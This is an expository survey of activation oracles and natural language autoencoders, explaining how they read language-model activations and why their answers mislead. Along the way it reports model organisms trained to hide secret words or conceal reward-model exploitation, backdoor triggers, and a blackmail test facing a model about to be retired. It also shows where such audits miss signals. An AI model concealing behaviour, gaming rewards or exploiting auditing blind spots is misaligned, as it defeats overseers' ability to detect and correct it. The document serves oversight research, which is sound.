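# Limits of trusting activation oracles: why an oracle's answers about a model's internals can be wrong or incomplete

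## How an activation oracle is built and what its answer should mean

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in the internal activations of another language model and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave the method its name and standard recipe in *Activation Oracles*. Language models can hold information that never appears in their replies, sometimes because a developer trained them to conceal it. Most earlier tools for finding this information need specialist skill and a new set-up for every question. With an oracle, the user picks some activations, types a question and reads the reply.

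That reply describes a list of several thousand numbers that no person can read directly. The reply may be right or the oracle may have made it up, and it would read much the same either way. How far to believe it depends on how the oracle turns the numbers into words and on what its training rewarded.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. Each layer has two working parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in:

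new vector = old vector + attention output + perceptron output

The running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information.

An activation is the residual-stream vector for one token after one layer. A 20-token sentence produces 720 activations in a 36-layer model. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation at a full stop can contain a good deal about the preceding sentence and something about what the model will write next.

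The literature on oracles often refers to two older tools for reading activations, the linear probe and the logit lens. A linear probe is a simple classifier, essentially a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, that researchers train to detect one chosen property, such as whether a film review is positive. Each new property needs a new probe and new labelled examples. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, needs no training. It applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation, as though the calculation stopped there, to score each token in the model's vocabulary. The resulting ranking of single tokens is often suggestive, but it is far from a statement about what the model is doing.

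### One query, step by step

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on several models, including a set that plays the word game Taboo. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each to hint at one secret word (such as "moon" or "gold") without stating it. Each copy is a model organism, meaning a model that researchers have trained to have a known hidden property. Because the experimenters know the word, they can mark the oracle's answer right or wrong, which they could not do with an ordinary model.

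To begin a query, the experimenter gives a prompt to the target model, the one under examination. In this case the prompt is "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and the target declines to reveal the word. While the target runs, software records its activations at a layer about halfway up. The experimenter may keep the activations for every token or only for a few. On Taboo, using only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn worked best.

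The oracle then gets its own prompt, which contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded activation (Karvonen and colleagues use a question mark), and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle does not see the target model's prompt, so it can learn about that prompt only through the placeholders.

The software then runs the oracle, and after the oracle's second layer it changes the vectors at the placeholder positions. Call the oracle's own vector at a placeholder h and the recorded activation v, and write |h| for the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The new vector is

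h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2). Dividing v by its length, 2, gives (0, 1). Multiplying by the length of h, 5, gives (0, 5), and adding h gives (3, 9). If v is instead (0, 200), an activation a hundred times as large, dividing by its length still gives (0, 1), and the result is still (3, 9). The formula keeps the activation's direction, meaning the proportions among its numbers, but discards its magnitude, so the oracle has no access to any information encoded in the vector's overall size.

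Activations from different layers vary in size, as do the differences between two models' activations, which experimenters sometimes inject instead. Matching every injected vector to the length of h lets one oracle accept them all without calibration. Earlier work replaced h with the injected vector, but with replacement at this layer, Karvonen and colleagues saw the vectors at the placeholders grow by a factor of 100,000 during training. Adding v to h solved the problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) doubled the strength of the injection, which would turn (3, 9) into (3, 14), and measured a small improvement. The oracle that Karvonen's group built for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, scales the injected vector to a fixed length and replaces h with it, so it too ignores magnitude.

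In the last step, the oracle's remaining layers process the placeholders together with the question, and the oracle writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the injected activations, the question and the words already written. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answer is plain text with no indication of certainty.

When a question has two possible answers, the experimenter can check the scores the oracle gave each one as well as the text it produced. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the experimenters asked an oracle built on the original recipe, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They compared its scores for the two words and put the options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes last.

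Scores like these are usually evaluated with AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and 0.20 on two positive cases, and 0.25 and 0.10 on two negative ones. It answers "no" every time, so its accuracy is 0.50. But the positive case scores higher in three of the four pairings, so its AUC is 0.75. Bauer and colleagues found this pattern on a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. The original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83, because it said "no" by default.

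### Where the method came from

In early 2024, two groups first proposed that a language model could describe activations in words, and they did this without training anything. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used a model's ability to repeat or summarise a message in its prompt. They put an activation where the message would be and asked the same model to summarise it. They tested the method on short descriptions of a game world, asking about the state of an object in it. The model's summaries recovered 60 to 80 per cent of this information, about as much as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

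Chen and colleagues also noticed a problem that affects oracles too, which is that some words in a description may not come from the activation. If the model describes an activation as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation might hold that whole thought, or it might hold only "Mount Everest", with the model adding the rest as a likely continuation. They therefore gave each word a relevancy score, which is its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. A word that scores near zero would probably have appeared without the activation.

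The other method is *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers moved an activation into a prompt designed to make the model reveal its content, such as a list of words each followed by its own copy, with the activation in the last place. They used similar prompts to trace how a model interprets a name from layer to layer. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", the early layers yielded "Great Britain", later ones "the Great Depression", and still later ones the king himself. The researchers caution that once the activation is moved, it can receive nothing more from its original prompt, but the model's later layers can add information of their own. A correct description therefore does not prove that the activation stored everything described.

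A model without special training has never processed an activation vector inserted partway through its computation, and it often handles one badly. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model for this task. They collected activations from a target model under various instructions, paired them with questions and answers, and fine-tuned a decoder on this data. In one example that Barez and colleagues reproduce, the target model is instructed to give "a brief sense of triumphant hubris". The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the reference answer describes self-assured victory. The LatentQA decoder was narrow because nearly all its training questions concerned instructions of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues kept the approach but broadened the training data, hoping to build a decoder that could handle any question.

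### What the training data reward

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Karvonen and colleagues leave the copied weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behaviour. Training takes about ten hours on one high-end processor for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Because the oracle starts as a copy, the injected vectors have the right number of entries and come from a model that represents things in much the same way. The oracle is also a complete language model, with everything the target had learned about the world. The same oracle is also used on fine-tuned versions of the target, such as the Taboo models, although it was never trained on their activations.

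The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. The smallest group, with 64,000 examples, comes from LatentQA. In these examples, the target model has a system prompt (a standing instruction, such as to behave like a pirate or keep a formal tone), and the oracle answers questions about that prompt. In some of them, the activations come only from the conversation after the system prompt, so the oracle has to infer the instruction from its effects.

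Another 336,000 examples are yes/no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. Given activations from "The city of Paris is in Italy", the oracle should answer "no" when asked whether the statement is true. Other questions ask about sentiment, verb tense, the gender of the person described, or whether a text mentions London. Two thirds of these examples supply a single activation from near the end of the text. Karvonen and colleagues chose this proportion because an oracle given activations from every token could solve many of the tasks by reconstructing the text and classifying it.

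In the remaining 600,000 examples, the oracle predicts the tokens just before or just after the stretch of text that the activations came from. The stretch and the prediction can each be up to 50 tokens long according to the appendix, but only 20 according to the main text. These examples need no labeling because the text contains the answers, so the supply is practically unlimited. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a training mixture that included this task beat one without it on most tests. The task also gives the oracle a great deal of practice at text inversion, which means answering by reconstructing the words around an activation.

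In all three cases, training gives the oracle a question and some activations, then adjusts the adapter to raise the probability of a reference answer. That answer comes from the source text, because nobody knows what the activations mean and so nobody can write it by inspecting them. For the system-prompt questions, another model writes the answer given the system prompt, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. For classification, the answer is a label that the dataset's makers attached to the text, and for prediction it is the text itself. The abstract of *LatentQA* accordingly calls its training data "pseudo-labeled".

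Training gives an oracle full credit for the reference answer whether it reads off what the target model represented or reconstructs the review from the activation and judges the tone itself. When the activation doesn't contain the answer, training still pushes the oracle to give one, because the most likely guess scores better on average than a refusal. Bauer and colleagues think this happens often with the LatentQA questions, which ask for details of a complicated prompt when the activations may not contain those details. Karvonen and colleagues say that they did not train their oracle to express uncertainty and that it often answers when its confidence is low.

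Better reference answers would help, and some exist. Bauer and colleagues had another model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first, but that might plausibly be answered from the activations over the first. Replacing only the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. This was the largest gain from any single change they made. Other oracles are trained on the target's behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes, as one comparison, an oracle trained both to predict what the target will do and to reconstruct its input. Such answers are closer to the target's own processing than dataset labels are, but they still record what a model wrote, and the activations themselves remain unlabelled.

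### What a trustworthy answer requires

An oracle's answer deserves trust only if three conditions hold: the activation contains the information, the oracle got the information from that activation, and the answer conveys it accurately without leaving out anything important. An example from Anthropic shows how some of these conditions can hold while others fail. Someone asks an oracle what the target model believes about its user, and the oracle replies that the user is Irish.

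The target's activation may contain several clues about the user's nationality, such as a turn of phrase and a place name, even if the target never combined them into a conclusion. An oracle trained to guess who people are can combine the clues itself and report the result as the target's conclusion. Anthropic counts this as a drawback of expressive readers. A linear probe can do little more than weigh up what is already in the vector, whereas an oracle is a whole language model with many layers left to process it. The line between reading a conclusion and inferring one is not sharp, because researchers usually call information decodable if some method can recover it from the activation, and a powerful enough method can recover a good deal that the target never worked out.

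The oracle might instead rebuild a sentence about Galway from the activation and draw the obvious inference, which a person with the transcript could do equally well. Or it might guess, because its stored knowledge makes one nationality more likely than another for that sort of conversation. The answer can be correct in either case. Scoring the oracle against a model organism will not by itself reveal where the answer came from, because the score measures only whether it was right. A useful comparison is a text-only baseline, a model that gets the relevant text and the same question but no activations.

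Even if the target did conclude that the user was Irish, the oracle may be unable to say so. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) introduces the term "AO-verbalizability" for an oracle's ability to turn what an activation represents into the intended answer, and distinguishes this from whether the concept is present at all. An oracle could also answer that the user is European, which is true but not very helpful. Or it could answer "Irish" but not mention that the target had also concluded the whole conversation was a test, since nobody asked about that. Anthropic concedes that oracles are "not exhaustive" and will not raise what their users do not think to ask about.

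Even an answer that passes on every count does not show whether the target model used the information. Barez and colleagues stress that an activation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. "The model believes the user is Irish" suggests that the belief affects what the model does, and reading the activation cannot establish that. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the direction that encodes the property and letting the model continue. If the activation is (3, 4) and the property lies along the second axis, the model continues with (3, 0). A marked change in its behaviour is evidence that the model used the information, provided the removal did not damage other information. If nothing changes, the model may have ignored the information, or it may have kept a second copy somewhere else.

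## What the chosen layers, tokens and questions leave out

A 36-layer model that reads a 4,000-token transcript computes 144,000 activations. An oracle query that supplies 50 tokens from one layer uses about one in 3,000 of them. The oracle also answers only what its prompt asks. Its answer can be accurate and still omit what matters most to an auditor, someone examining the model for hidden or unsafe behaviour. The loss of information is less than proportional, because a single activation can summarise much of the text before it. But some information is readable only at certain layers or at a few tokens, and the auditor usually has to choose the layer and tokens before knowing where that information is.

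### Layers

The original recipe trains an oracle on activations from 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the target model. Bauer and colleagues suspected that a depth between the last two would work better, and trained oracles on different layers of Qwen3-8B with the same amount of data. Layer 22, at 62 per cent depth, performed best, scoring 0.025 higher on their benchmark than layer 18, the halfway point. Using five neighbouring layers together, 21 to 25, did better still, with a reported gain of 0.05. The extra layers helped most on tasks that compare a fine-tuned model with its original, but they also lengthen the oracle's input and slow its training. Bauer and colleagues therefore advise that a single layer at about 65 per cent depth gives most of the benefit, though the best depth may vary with the model and the application.

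The best layer to read from varies. When Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with secrets, such as the Taboo models, activations from 50 per cent depth gave better results than activations from 75 per cent. On simple classification, depth hardly mattered between 25 and 75 per cent, but results fell sharply at 10 per cent and below. Early layers may hold less of the relevant information, but the oracle had also never trained on them, so the experiment cannot show which caused the drop. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains a different activation reader, reports its best scores for Qwen3-4B at layer 27 of 36, later than the 50 per cent depth that worked better on the models with secrets.

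A layer that is best on average can still be the wrong one for a particular fact. The clearest case comes from a natural language autoencoder, which pairs a model that describes an activation in words with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applied the method to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models and to conceal this. Reward models score a model's replies during training, and one of the errors was a preference for recipes that include chocolate.

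An autoencoder trained just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias, and some named the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about it. Descriptions from autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through never mentioned reward models, although they often mentioned the individual biases. An auditor who read only the later layer would have correctly learned about the chocolate but missed the reason for it. Earlier work with a different method had also found the reward-model concept before the midpoint and not in later layers, which suggests that the concept is missing from the later activations rather than missed by the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that earlier work to decide which layer to try, but an auditor facing an unfamiliar model has no such guide.

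Supplying many layers at once is a partial remedy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested autoencoders on Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B. For six of the secret words, including "snow" and "flag", their standard autoencoder named the word more reliably from an early-layer activation than from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on. A second version, which takes in layers 8 to 35 together, recovered those six words more often and did about as well or better on their other tests. But this version is still trained to rebuild only layer 24, so training doesn't reward it for mentioning something it finds in layer 10 unless that also helps to rebuild layer 24.

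### Token positions

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the fact that, if the system prompt stays the same, every activation before the user's message is identical whatever the user writes. Those activations therefore contain no information about the message for an oracle to report. Later positions tend to hold more information about the model's answer. According to the post *NLA Thought Anchors*, an autoencoder's descriptions include the answer more often for tokens closer to the point where the model gives it.

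Some information is spread over many tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, that is, to abandon a line of reasoning and try another. When the oracle received only the final token's activation, its explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. With activations from the last 50 tokens, they scored 2.10, which is still poor. As a baseline, Qwen3-8B answered the same question from the full text, and did about as well as the oracle with 20 tokens and worse than the oracle with 50. A researcher who had tested only the last token would have concluded that the oracle was nearly useless for this task. Invented answers also became less common, roughly linearly, as the oracle received activations from more tokens.

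More tokens do not always help. Karvonen and colleagues compared the whole prompt with a single well-chosen token on four tests, and the whole prompt gave better results on all of them except Taboo, which involves naming a secret word. On Taboo, a decoder trained only on questions about system prompts named the word 4.4 per cent of the time from the whole prompt and 21.6 per cent of the time from the token that opens the assistant's turn. When the oracle had to name the user's gender, which the target model had learned but denied knowing, the last ten tokens gave slightly better results than the full sequence (99.5 per cent against 97.0). The experimenters could find these settings because they knew the right answers. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such tuning may be difficult in a real audit, and they recommend the full sequence as the default.

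Tuning on known answers can also make an oracle look better than it is. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the target model adds a section sign to its reply when it classifies a prompt as a test. To predict the sign, the experimenters gave an oracle activations from before the sign appeared, taken at three depths and 11 positions. The best combination was 75 per cent depth, just before the target began its reasoning, with a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. With other combinations the oracle showed little or no ability, except on one set in which the first word of the prompt revealed the answer. The same base model without oracle training reached 0.580 at its own best setting. Much of the oracle's apparent success at the chosen position therefore came from choosing that position after the labels were known.

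### Sampling a long transcript

Auditors often read only a sample of tokens because reading every one takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness of being tested if any of the descriptions did. On this test, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own text did.

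The researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to sampling. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the passage in which the model voiced its suspicion was a small part of them. An illustration with made-up numbers shows how easily 50 samples can miss such a passage. Suppose that 40 tokens out of 4,000 carry the signal. Each random sample has a 99 per cent chance of landing somewhere else, so the chance that all 50 do is

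0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

or about 60 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 300 samples. If the 40 tokens sit together in one passage, even spacing is more efficient: a reading at every fortieth token, 100 in all, is certain to land in it.

Even when an auditor samples a relevant token, the reading may not reveal the signal. If it does so only half the time, the chance of missing the signal with 50 random samples rises to 0.995^50, or about 78 per cent. Something similar seems to have happened in the blackmail test, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also read tokens right beside the passage containing the suspicion, and it was missing from those descriptions too. Sampling more tokens might not have been enough to reveal it.

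Reading every activation requires generating a lot of text. The Anthropic autoencoders write about 500 tokens per activation, so describing a 4,000-token response at one layer takes two million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and audits of production models often involve longer ones. The autoencoders they released for open models write about 130 tokens per activation, which is still 520,000 tokens for the same response. An oracle can give a shorter answer about a whole window of tokens, but someone still has to choose the windows, and each new question requires running all the queries again.

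Choosing tokens well can save computation. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions, one at every position in four collections of transcripts. A second model judged whether each description concerned the threat under investigation. Only 1 to 30 per cent did in three of the collections, which covered lies, Taboo secrets, and instructions hidden in a text. In the fourth, most descriptions concerned the threat, so the choice of token hardly mattered.

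The researchers compared two ways of choosing which 5 per cent of token positions to read. One chose at random, and the other ranked tokens by their place in the conversation, such as whether they belonged to the user's message or to the formatting just before the reply. A method succeeded if it found at least one relevant description. The figures below give each method's success rate as a share of the rate achieved by reading every position.

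| Collection | Random 5% | Ranked 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 76.1% | 99.5% |
| Taboo secrets | 59.4% | 95.8% |

On the lies, the ranking kept only 81.3 per cent, because the evidence was scattered over the whole conversation. The test conditions were favourable. Torrielli and colleagues fitted the ranking to transcripts whose relevant positions they already knew, and each collection puts its threat in much the same place every time. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens. An auditor who does not yet know what the threat is would have no labelled positions to fit the ranking to, and could not rely on regular placement.

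Another way to reduce the number of activations to describe is to average them over a window. Bazzani and Mossing found that this works when the information is present throughout the window and fails when it is concentrated at one token. If one activation in 16 carries a signal, averaging leaves it at a sixteenth of its strength. Taboo words are most readable at the start of the assistant's turn, and they became harder to recover with every increase in window size. In another test, a tool had broken and the model had made up the result without saying so. Wider windows helped up to the length of the made-up passage, then hurt. Training an autoencoder on averaged activations recovered some of what averaging lost, but the best width still depends on what the auditor is looking for.

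### Targeted questions and unprompted descriptions

The wording of a question also limits what an auditor learns from an oracle, since the answers will not cover what nobody asks about. An autoencoder takes no question, so its descriptions can include things the auditor had not considered.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers followed this up and found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation.

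An oracle can also answer an open question, but its answer may leave out what matters. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. They then fed an oracle the differences between the fine-tuned and original activations and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent that worked from the oracle's answers averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the topic without noticing anything wrong with the advice. An answer such as "finance" is correct but would give an auditor no cause for concern. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible for most of these models, which behaved normally outside their topic.

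Unprompted descriptions also leave things out, because they are short and training favours details that help rebuild the activation, which may not be the ones an auditor cares about. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their autoencoders' descriptions during training. Over the first 100 rounds, the descriptions became better at indicating when a book was written or what technique might solve a mathematics problem. After that they became worse at both, even though the rebuilt activations kept improving, probably because details more useful for rebuilding replaced less useful ones. An auditor with a specific suspicion should therefore ask about it directly rather than wait for a description to mention it.

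### Information that may not go into words

Even with the right layer, tokens and question, an auditor could learn nothing if the activation holds the information in a form that no activation reader can express in language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility and call it speculative. Their example is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model so that it appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, the trigger. The model may be unable to state its trigger even though other methods can detect it.

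*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one such method. In its example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", which the model splits into four tokens. The method examines the weights of the suspect model's early layers and scores all 49,152 vocabulary tokens, with no information about the phrase or whether a backdoor exists. It ranks "ledger" first. An auditor could then try likely completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes.

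Finding a trigger with a method based on weights does not show that a verbal method would miss it. If a verbal method did miss it, there would be a simpler explanation than the trigger being impossible to put into words. The trigger is stored in the weights, and the activations from a prompt that does not contain it may carry no trace of it for an oracle to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that inexpressible content has not so far held back their audits. This is mild reassurance at best, since an audit that misses something for lack of words would not usually reveal that it had.

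There is some evidence against a strict version of the worry, that a reader can express only what the target could have reported itself. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a prose passage, and the native language of someone writing in English. They gave it either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of a few activations from the text, and worded the request in 32 ways. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate from the descriptions. Its activations therefore held information that it could not report when asked directly, but that a trained reader could put into words. However, English has ordinary words for age, period and language, so the result is little evidence about information that has no such words.

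### States and algorithms

An oracle describes what an activation contains, but different calculations can produce the same content. Suppose a model is working out 17 × 6, and a reader finds "102" in the activation just before the answer. The model may have remembered the product or added 60 and 42. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles give answers without exposing the mechanism behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly say that autoencoders cannot currently show how a model combines information across layers or what algorithm it runs.

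A description that names a method doesn't prove that the model used it. In the mathematics test of Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B has to answer without any written working. A judge credits the autoencoder if its description mentions a technique that would plausibly lead to the model's answer, such as Vieta's formula for the roots of a polynomial. For many problems, a reader could guess such a technique from the question alone, and the scoring doesn't check whether the model used it.

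Explaining why a model gave a particular answer is also difficult. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they tried to tell from an autoencoder's description whether the square had misled the model. None of their improvements to the autoencoder raised its score on this test, nor did training it beyond the first 100 rounds.

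They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite an experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues in which activation readers were no better than a model with only the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. An activation comes from a single run, so to find out whether the square made the difference, Bazzani and Mossing had to remove it and ask the question again.

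## Answers taken from the surrounding text or from the oracle's own knowledge

An oracle can reach a correct answer by text inversion or by using knowledge stored in its own weights. Either way, we learn nothing about the target model beyond the text in its prompt.

An oracle's answer often combines the surrounding text with the oracle's own knowledge. Suppose the target reads the words "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and a user asks an oracle for the country's currency. The oracle replies that it is the New Zealand dollar. It would give the same reply whether the target had already represented the dollar and the oracle read this from the activation, or the oracle recovered only the words "New Zealand" and supplied the dollar itself.

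The difference is harmless with currencies, but it matters when a target conceals something, because the transcript then lacks the answer and the oracle's stored knowledge may be wrong about it. An oracle that scores well by relying on the transcript and its stored knowledge will fail or guess in the cases where an auditor most needs it.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers from two forerunners of the activation oracle, Patchscopes and the LatentQA decoder, came from the surrounding text or from the answering model's own knowledge. The paper defines privileged information as information a researcher can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

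### How much text an activation gives away

Karvonen and colleagues train an oracle to predict nearby words, and in half of the examples it has to predict the words that come before the activations. The activations come from other tokens, so the oracle has to infer these words rather than copy them, which is the simplest form of text inversion.

Li and colleagues measured how much of a model's input text can be recovered from its activations. They trained models to reconstruct the input from layer 15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset. They tested these models on a different kind of sentence and compared the reconstructions with the originals using BLEU, a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is an exact match. The models scored 95.5 when given the activations from every token.

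The two inverters recovered much less from a single activation at the last token, where the better one scored 13.3. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", keeping the structure, subject and year but losing the stadium's name. An oracle that receives the full sequence, the default Karvonen's group recommends, therefore has access to nearly the whole text, while one that receives a single activation has something more like the gist.

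### Questions that the text alone can answer

Earlier researchers had tested Patchscopes and the LatentQA decoder on a set of simple factual relations. Each question asks for a fact about something mentioned in the input text: a country's currency, a food's country of origin, an athlete's sport or playing position, a product's manufacturer, or a star's constellation. Li's group reran these tests and added a text-only baseline, which used the same language model without special training.

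On Llama-3.1-8B, the text-only baseline averaged 0.64, the LatentQA decoder 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38. On Ministral-8B, the figures were 0.68, 0.61 and 0.27. Patchscopes came last even though its marking was generous. The experimenters inserted each activation at every layer of the reading model in turn and counted the question as right if any of the outputs contained the answer. Its average was also unstable, rising from 0.38 to 0.49 on Llama when they ran the same test with the computations in a different order.

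A high score on this test is not evidence that the decoder has privileged information, because a model can get one without access to the target. Li and colleagues conclude that the test can show only whether the target's processing has removed information about the input. Equal scores don't prove that the decoder ignored the activations, however. It scored higher than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and lower on the origins of foods (0.45 against 0.58), so the two did not make identical mistakes.

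They next checked whether text inversion could explain the decoder's performance. An inverter rebuilt the input from the activations, and an ordinary Llama model then answered the question from the rebuilt text. This two-step method also averaged 0.64 across the six relations. The decoder scored eight points higher on both questions about athletes, a lead the rebuilt text does not explain. Some of that lead may come from the scoring, which only counted answers that appeared in the first 20 tokens and so penalised the ordinary model's wordier replies.

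With one activation, the comparison is less clear. The best two-step version averaged about 0.31, below the 0.38 that Patchscopes reached with its many attempts, but well above the 0.10 it reached when it was also limited to reading from one layer and writing to one layer. These results show that the activations hold enough text for a reader to score well by rebuilding it, but not that readers actually do this.

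*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) presents the two-step method as an advantage. An inverter writes text from the activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers from that text alone. A user can read the intermediate text to see what came from the activation, which isn't possible when a single model reads the activation and answers at once. The separate model can still add its own knowledge, but a user can see what it added.

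### One model reading another

A decoder from a different model family would share none of the target's weights, which would make it easier to tell whether an answer reflects the target's knowledge or the decoder's own. Li and colleagues tried this by training Ministral to read Llama's activations. The decoder's average score on the factual relations fell from 0.64 to 0.08, and its score on currencies fell from 0.79 to zero. When given a sentence about a battalion in Vietnam and asked for the country of origin, the decoder replied that a new species of butterfly came from Australia. Patchscopes, using a learned linear map between the two models, gave inconsistent results.

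The Ministral decoder did usually get the topic right on questions like those in its training, which were about how an assistant would express itself. Li's group say that they may not have trained it well enough and that they do not consider cross-model reading impossible.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* adds an adapter, a small network that turns one activation into a series of vectors that the reading model can process like ordinary tokens. The researchers first train the adapter to rebuild the input text, a task called text inversion, then train the adapter and the reader together to answer questions about that text. Qwen3-4B reading Llama's activations scored 0.274 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 0.286 for Llama reading its own. So a model from one family can read activations from another. But the questions concern the input, such as a person's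 profession or the gist of a passage, and the first stage of training deliberately teaches text inversion. The scores therefore don't show whether the reader can extract information that is stored in the other model but absent from the text.

Li's group also ask which description a user should believe when two readers in cross-model reading describe the same activation differently. Readers from the same family can also disagree. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares an oracle's answers with an autoencoder's descriptions of the same activations and finds that the two share only a minority of their concepts.

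### When the reader and the target know different facts

The most direct way to find out which model's knowledge an answer reflects is to train the two models on different facts. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target, but not the reader, on 500 short biographies and interviews for each person. Then they prompted the target with only a name, such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and asked the reader about that person.

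The PersonaQA dataset has three versions. In the plausible version, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The shuffled version swaps attributes between people, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is invented, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

With the plausible biographies, the LatentQA decoder named the right country 72 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the text-only baseline. With the shuffled biographies, the decoder's score fell to 3 per cent, and 94 per cent of its answers matched the original, unshuffled countries. The target had learned a new country for each person, but the decoder still gave the one that the name suggests. Its lead over the baseline on the plausible biographies is therefore not clear evidence that it was reading the target. In a repeat of the test with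 Ministral, the decoder's score for countries dropped from 100 per cent on the plausible version to 1 per cent on the shuffled one.

On the fantasy version, every method scored zero on all six attributes. The target model had learned these facts. When Li's group asked it to complete sentences about the people, its accuracy ranged from 50 per cent for board games to 92 per cent for music. The test is harsh, though, because a method must both find the fact in the activation and produce a word like "Veloria" that it was not trained on.

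Repeated guessing may explain much of one set of results that seemed to show some reading of activations. On the shuffled version, Patchscopes named the right sport 24 per cent of the time and the right board game 27 per cent, but it had an attempt for every layer of the reading model, and there are few popular sports to guess from. A text-only model given the same number of attempts scored 19 per cent on both.

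They then taught the reader about the fantasy world, using a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained the reader on 160 of these people and tested it on the rest. Finally, they gave the trained reader activations from a target that had never encountered the fantasy world. The table gives the LatentQA decoder's accuracy, averaged over the six attributes.

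| What the target had learned | What the reader had learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible biographies | No biographies | 33% |
| Shuffled biographies | No biographies | 3.5% |
| Fantasy biographies | No biographies | 0% |
| Fantasy biographies, larger set | Part of the same set | 24% |
| No biographies | Part of the larger fantasy set | 27% |

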